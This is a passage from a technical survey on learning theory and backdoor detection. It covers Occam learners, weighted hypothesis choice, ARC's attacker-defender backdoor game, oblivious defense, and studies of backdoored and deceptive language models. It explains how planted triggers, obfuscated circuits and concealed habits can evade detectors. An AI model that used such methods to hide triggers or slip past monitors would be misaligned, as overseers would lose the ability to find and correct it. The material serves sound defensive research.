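For neural networks, the corresponding question is how sensitive training is to small differences in computation and parameters. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a scheming model uses ten of those steps to decide to perform well in training, it diverts about 0.1% of its computation from the task. Having a simpler goal might save it 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, but he thinks both could be too small to matter next to noise from such things as when training stops. He calls this insensitivity "slack". It has the same effect as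 slack in a size limit, because training that is insensitive to a 0.1% difference in computation can't exclude a behavior that uses 0.1% of it.

### Hypotheses with no removable part

A learner that cannot find the smallest hypothesis can still simplify the one it has. A circuit has *no removable part* if replacing any gate with a constant, or with one of the gate's own inputs, makes the circuit mislabel at least one example in the sample. The learner can produce such a circuit by trying every replacement of this kind, keeping any that leaves all the examples correctly labeled, and repeating until none does. Each replacement it keeps removes at least one gate, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

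Preserving the labels in the sample is a weaker requirement than preserving the circuit's answers on all inputs. Yianni and Allahyar use a simplification that meets the stricter requirement. It deletes gates that have a constant input or do not lead to the output. This never changes an answer, so every working trigger remains.

Replacements that only have to agree with the sample do remove the additions described above. In h′, the trigger circuit T outputs no on every example, so the learner can replace its output with a constant no. This makes b, T and the selecting gates redundant, leaving only h. In the running example, this turns the four-gate circuit back into the target. The same kind of replacement would have removed the unnecessary third requirement that the greedy cover learner returned earlier.

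So a learner can remove detachable additions like these without coming near the exact minimum, however much slack it has. In this respect, requiring that a hypothesis have no removable parts is more useful than limiting its size. That requirement preserves the part of Christiano's argument that works by deleting gates the task never uses.

Removing unnecessary gates doesn't eliminate wrong behavior that comes from gates the rule needs to fit the sample. Suppose there are six attributes, the target is "attribute 1 is yes, and attribute 3 is no," and in the sample attribute 1 is yes exactly when attribute 5 or attribute 6 is. The rule "attribute 5 or 6 is yes, and attribute 3 is no" then fits the sample with three gates, one more than the target. No gate can be removed if the sample has positive examples with only attribute 5, others with only attribute 6, and negative examples that fail each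 half of the rule. Yet the rule is wrong whenever attribute 3 is no and attribute 1 differs from "attribute 5 or 6 is yes." Exact minimality would exclude this rule because the target is smaller. An obfuscated circuit may be an extreme case, in which every gate has been made to affect the output on some input.

A hypothesis with no removable part can also be much larger than necessary. Suppose there are 200 negative examples, and the conjunction needs requirements that together cover them all. Two requirements cover 100 examples each, with no overlap. A hundred others cover two examples each, one from each half, also with no overlap. A conjunction of those hundred has no removable requirement, since each covers two examples that no other does, but it is fifty times longer than the shortest conjunction, which uses only the first two.

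Removing parts of a circuit can even make an exception broader. Suppose h mislabels one example in a sample of 70,000, and an exact match on 200 attributes corrects it. The correction as a whole has to stay, but the learner can remove most of its 200 conditions. If the instances are uniformly random, about sixteen conditions are enough to distinguish this example from the rest of the sample, because 2¹⁶ is about 65,000. With only those conditions left, the exception applies to roughly one instance in 65,000 instead of one in 2²⁰⁰. All of these instances except the corrected example lie outside the sample, so the smaller circuit still fits the sample but makes more errors on new instances.

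### Choosing by weight

A size limit treats all hypotheses within it alike. A learner could instead choose at random among all consistent hypotheses, giving each a probability proportional to 2^(−length), so that shorter ones are more likely. The version of the Occam theorem without a length limit uses the same weight. The learner in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) applies a stricter form of this preference, always taking the shortest consistent predictor under a code of this kind.

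This works only if length is measured in bits. If each gate halved a circuit's weight, the total weight would be infinite, because the number of circuits grows faster with size than their weights would shrink.

Let a clean hypothesis h take L bits, and let t be a |t|-bit description of a trigger. Adding the trigger to h gives a hypothesis of L + c + |t| bits, where c is the fixed number of bits needed to encode "except when" and describe the alternative behavior. Any single trigger makes the hypothesis much less likely. For example, if |t| = 200 and c = 10, the altered hypothesis is 2²¹⁰ times less likely than h.

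But there are 2²⁰⁰ such patterns, and a learner that picks any one of them ends up with a trigger. The total weight of the altered hypotheses is

Σ 2^−(L + c + |t|) = 2^−L · 2^−c · Σ 2^−|t|, summed over all triggers t.

In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the last sum is at most 1, and for the 200-bit patterns it is exactly 1. Having to name the trigger lowers the weight of each altered version of h, but the number of possible triggers offsets this. Only the fixed overhead remains, so the altered versions together have 2^−c times the weight of h. The data hardly change this, since a sample of 70,000 examples rules out at most 70,000 of the 2²⁰⁰ patterns.

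The next table compares three ways of choosing between h and its versions with one 200-bit trigger, for c = 10.

| How the learner chooses | Probability of a trigger |
| --- | --- |
| the shortest consistent hypothesis | 0 |
| at random, by weight 2^(−length) | about 1 in 1,000 |
| at random, all hypotheses within a slack of 210 bits equally likely | almost 1 |

A learner that returns each hypothesis with equal probability is 2²⁰⁰ times as likely to return an altered version as to return h. The last two learners could return the same hypotheses and differ only in how often they return each one.

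The result depends on what counts as unwanted. If the alternative behavior is one specific circuit of 10,000 gates, describing it takes about 300,000 bits, so the overhead c is at least that large and the learner will effectively never choose it. If the behavior already exists somewhere inside a million-gate h, pointing to it takes about 20 bits, and the odds of choosing it rise to roughly one in a million. If any departure from h is unwanted, we add up the weights of all possible behaviors as well. The bits used to name each behavior then also cancel, and c shrinks to the number of bits needed to say "except when". That number depends on the description language. If it is 3, the altered versions together have an eighth of the weight of h.

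Weighting therefore protects well against elaborate additions that the task does not already require, but poorly against some arbitrary exception somewhere. It also can't strictly exclude any consistent hypothesis, because each one keeps some probability.

Trained neural networks seem to be closer to this kind of weighted choice than to exact minimization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) accurately predicted which Boolean functions networks learn under the usual training method by combining the probability that the architecture gives to each function with how well the function fits the data. The preference for simple functions exactly offset the exponential growth in the number of functions with complexity, which is the same cancellation as in the sum above. Keinath-Esmail and Louis, in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*,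 describe this as a "softer, exponential bias" rather than a choice of the simplest function. Work reviewed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that the preference weakens when the network's settings make its behavior more chaotic. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether it is useful to treat this preference as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal weighting of programs, because any predictor favors simplicity under some measure of description length. The experiments measured the complexity of whole functions, so they support the exponential form of the weighting but do not determine the size of c, on which the frequency of triggers depends.

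## Detecting hidden exceptions by learning

A nearly smallest hypothesis can contain an exception so rare that no example in the sample reveals it. To detect such an exception, we can label a fresh batch of random instances with the suspect hypothesis and train a new hypothesis on them. Because the exception is rare, the batch will probably miss it too, so the new hypothesis should follow the normal rule even on inputs that trigger the exception. If the two hypotheses disagree about an input, that input may be a trigger.

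In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this idea into a game and proved results about it. They call the exception a *backdoor*, the usual term for a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs.

### The game

An attacker plants a backdoor, and a defender has to notice when an input activates it. Both know a tolerance ε and a class F of functions that label n-bit instances yes or no. The game has four moves.

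1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over the instances and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws an instance x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a second function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of instances, weighted by their probability.
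4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random instance or f* with x*. The defender must say which pair it is.

The defender gets a full description of the function it receives but never sees the other one. It can also draw instances from the distribution and label them with its function. It *accepts* if it judges the pair to be the honest one and *rejects* otherwise, so guessing at random wins half the time. If the attacker finds no valid f*, the defender automatically wins when the coin selects the second pair.

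In the running example with four attributes, f could be the two-gate target. If all sixteen instances are equally likely and the random draw is 1101, the attacker can choose the four-gate version with a trigger at that instance, provided ε is at least 1/16.

The defender judges a function together with an input because a backdoor can be undetectable from the function alone. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant backdoors that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find even with full access to the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the problem to a large class of deep networks, in which models with and without backdoors can be statistically indistinguishable even to someone who sees every weight.

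### Why chance must pick the trigger

If the attacker could pick x*, it would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and set x* to an instance where they differ. Either function could then be the original, and in general the defender could only guess.

It also matters that x* is drawn after the attacker chooses f. Christiano and colleagues show this with the class of functions 1ₐ, where 1ₐ answers yes only on the instance a, and all 2ⁿ instances are equally likely. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, it could take the function that answers yes only on x* as f, and 1_b as f*, for a random b. These differ only on x* and b, and the attacker has removed the exception at x* instead of adding one there. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a random function from the class and an unrelated random instance, so it can only guess, even though the class has VC dimension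 1.

In the actual game, the attacker must first commit to some f = 1ₐ. The trigger x* almost certainly differs from a, so f returns no on x* and f* must return yes. The only such f* in the class returns yes on x* alone. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns yes on the instance that comes with it. This method fails only if a random instance equals a, which has probability 1/16 for four attributes and about one in a million for twenty.

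### Learning from small batches and voting

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Reliable defense is possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. With d for the VC dimension, their proof gives a defender that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. It also shows that no defender can do better than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as this is above one half.

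The defender who achieves the first figure uses the suspect function as a source of labels:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random instances and label them with the suspect function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the given input.
3. Repeat with many fresh batches and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote differs from the suspect function's own answer.

Suppose the defender has received f* and x*. With probability at most 1/5, a batch of this length is contaminated, meaning that it contains an instance on which f and f* differ. In every other batch the labels match f, so the learner is in effect learning f. The vote then outweighs the contaminated batches. Longer batches would improve the predictions but be contaminated more often.

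Voting does not remove the learner's own errors, because the learner can get a difficult instance wrong every time. The proof uses a prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that errs with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples. This bound is an average over random instances, and it applies to x* only because x* is also drawn at random. An attacker who could choose x* might pick an instance that the learner reliably gets wrong.

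For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each batch has 200,000 instances, and each prediction from a clean batch errs with probability at most 0.5%. The proof bounds the probability of rejecting an honest pair at 1% and the probability of accepting a triggered pair at 2%. With 2,000 batches, contamination adds less than 0.005%. The defender therefore wins with probability about 98.5%, after labeling 400 million instances.

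| ε | Instances per batch | Confidence the defense guarantees | Limit for any defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The limit in the last column comes from the following attack. The attacker takes d instances that F can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It labels the d − 1 instances at random to get f, and reverses only the label of x* to get f*. Both functions look like random labelings, so when the defender receives one of the d − 1 instances, it can only guess which one it has been given, f or f*.

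This defense catches rare exceptions most easily, even though ordinary training is least likely to expose them. For VC dimension 1,000, the dimension-based bound given earlier requires 8.3 million examples. An exception that affects one instance in 10,000 would almost certainly appear among them. One that affects one instance in ten million has about a 44% chance of not appearing, but the defense would catch it with high confidence.

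The same holds for the million-gate circuits of the previous section, whose 42-million-bit descriptions limit their VC dimension to about 42 million. Batches of 4.2 billion instances would reduce the probability of failure to about 3% for any exception that affects fewer than one instance in 21 billion. That includes the 35-attribute trigger that slack allowed, if it is chosen at random.

A variant of the defense replaces relearning with a weighted random choice like the one discussed earlier. The defender multiplies the starting weight of each hypothesis h by e^(−m·D), where D is the share of instances on which h disagrees with the suspect function. The defender then draws one hypothesis according to these weights and compares its answer on the given input with the suspect function's. A small change to the suspect function has only a limited effect on the draw. With m = 1/ε, switching from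 f to f* raises the probability of any h by a factor of at most e² (about 7.4). This variant needs one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and for suitable starting weights its guarantee is worse than the voting method's by only a logarithmic factor.

### Defenders with limited time

Haussler and colleagues' method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities. Without this condition on ε, the theorem above would rule out defense for almost every class.

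Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defense is the same, except that a PAC learner makes the predictions, with its error and failure probability both set to δ/12. For 99% confidence, 922 votes are enough.

A class with an efficient Occam algorithm is therefore efficiently defendable if two conditions hold. The learner's hypotheses must be quick to evaluate, as the Occam theorem already requires. Every target must also have a polynomial-length description in the learner's language. This second condition is needed because the Occam bound grows with the size of the target, while Christiano and colleagues' definition of PAC learning lets the running time depend only on n and the tolerances. They assume that the functions in F have polynomial-length descriptions, so the condition holds whenever the learner uses the same language as F.

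Their definition does not require the relearned hypothesis to belong to F or to be nearly smallest, so a learner can serve as a detector even if its hypotheses are much larger than the smallest one. These hypotheses may contain other exceptions, but a random trigger will seldom be one of them.

Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. Suppose F contains 2ⁿ functions, each with its own random labels. Any two of them differ on about half of all instances, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender can accept everything. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because its labels follow no pattern. Christiano and colleagues prove this separation in a model where programs can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give an example without one. They also describe a version in which the attacker always has a valid f*. In that version,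 each function's description names one instance with a special label, and the defender checks whether its input is that instance.

Decision trees are a more natural case. When all instances are equally likely, a defender can protect trees with at most s leaves, for polynomial s, by running the suspect tree once. The defender counts the different attributes the tree tests before reaching a leaf, and rejects if a random instance would reach that leaf with probability δ/s or less. For s = 1,000 and 99% confidence, the defender rejects if the tree tests 17 or more different attributes.

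The proof uses the instances that reach the same leaf as x* in both trees. The trees disagree on all of them, so their share is at most ε. If x* reached a shallow leaf in both trees, this share would be larger than ε, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. A random x* seldom reaches a deep leaf of f, since f has only s leaves and each deep one receives a tiny share of the instances. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in f*. An exception in a tree needs a long chain of checks, and the defender can detect it by the length of that chain. Here ε must be below δ²/s², or one in ten billion in this example. No learner could be as fast, because this defender draws no examples.

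Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits, by contrast, are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and a strong form of program obfuscation. No efficient defender then does noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker makes f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ instances. The absence of an efficient Occam algorithm for circuits would not by itself rule out an efficient defender, since the defender might use another method. Whether Boolean formulas are efficiently defendable is an open question.

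In the result for circuits, the attacker can write f* directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training data. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples could therefore learn the rule by running the same training procedure. Conversely, training cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

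Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of sixteen numbers, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all sixteen numbers, both stayed at chance. The defender needs representative examples of triggers, though, which access to a model's weights does not automatically provide.

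### When the attacker picks the input

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles in the game. Nature chooses the distribution and the true labels, and the attacker chooses the input. The defender computes an answer that the attacker cannot influence much, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and does not try to detect anything.

They illustrate the approach with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, run the program to get x + u and y − u, then run it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls has a random input, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. A backdoor at the pair (x, y) has almost no effect, because we hardly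 ever run the program on that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. In the linear case, the basic method needs no labeled examples, and the number of times it runs the model does not grow with the number of attributes n. However, it can amplify small inaccuracies in the model's ordinary answers by a factor of about n. For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

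These methods work without a random trigger, but the defender must know what form the true labels take. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary because, if the distribution can be arbitrary, cleaning a model by running it on chosen inputs in general takes at least as many resources as learning from scratch.

### Whether the defense carries over to deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues studied the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive model that behaves almost identically in training, and x* is an input that shows the deceptive model that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why learning and voting would probably not work against such a model.

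One reason is that a deceptive model would use careful reasoning to pick the inputs on which it departs from its usual behavior, whereas the proof relies on a trigger drawn at random. The other is that ordinary training produced the deceptive model, so training a new model from scratch could easily produce another deceptive one. ARC similarly worries that many other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one may favor goal-directed strategies, because these are so general.

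A shared fault can arise without any deception. When attribute 4 matches attribute 1 throughout the sample, as in the earlier example, a rule that checks attribute 4 instead of attribute 1 fits just as well. If we use that rule to label new batches from the same distribution, a new learner may return the same rule. The two rules then agree even on inputs where they are wrong, so the defender accepts.

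Recent experiments with language models show that relearning can remove a hidden exception or preserve it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained models with a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger, then trained student models on their output. The original models refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.7%, slightly less than models never exposed to the backdoor (2.2%). This supports the relearning step of the defense, though most of the results come from a single training run. Students trained on the original models' full output probabilities sometimes inherited the backdoor, with refusal rates of up to 85.5%, so a defender should relearn from sampled answers only.

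Broader properties did pass through sampled text. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on the questions of a science benchmark, the students scored higher on it even when they had seen only number sequences from those teachers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note that a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher can even inherit misalignment from unrelated data. They show how to recover an inherited trait from the changes in the student's parameters without knowing the trait in advance, and they test the method on preferences for particular animals.

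A relearned model that shares the fault may still reveal it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) started with 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it. When asked directly, these models admitted the habit 22% of the time on average, while students trained on their output admitted it 65% of the time. The students seem to have learned about the habit more readily than they learned to conceal it. The gain largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model. This method needs a student that inherits the fault, whereas comparing answers needs one without it. A deceptive model would hide its habit by reasoning strategically about tests, which none of the 14 models did.

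The result for circuits is also relevant, because trained networks are hard to understand even though nobody has obfuscated them. But developers can observe all of training, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. The defender could easily win with the secret key the attacker used to construct the circuit. ARC therefore suggests versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation or the attacker has limited computing power.

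Christiano and colleagues have more hope for *mechanistic* defenses, which examine how a function computes its answer, as the depth check for decision trees does. For formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It computes "the last two attributes are yes" except on the instance where every attribute but the last is yes. The obvious way to write this formula includes a gate that almost never outputs yes on random inputs, which would reveal the trigger. Read's version nests the conditions so that every gate receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender would probably have to rewrite the formula before checking its gates.

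*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a similar, practical method. It estimates how well trusted examples account for a model's behavior on a new input and flags the input if they account for it poorly. On language models with several types of backdoor, it ranked a triggered input as more anomalous than a normal one at least 98% of the time, even when obfuscation defeated detectors that inspect the model's internal activations. The method needs trusted data, and its main tests used deliberately planted backdoors.
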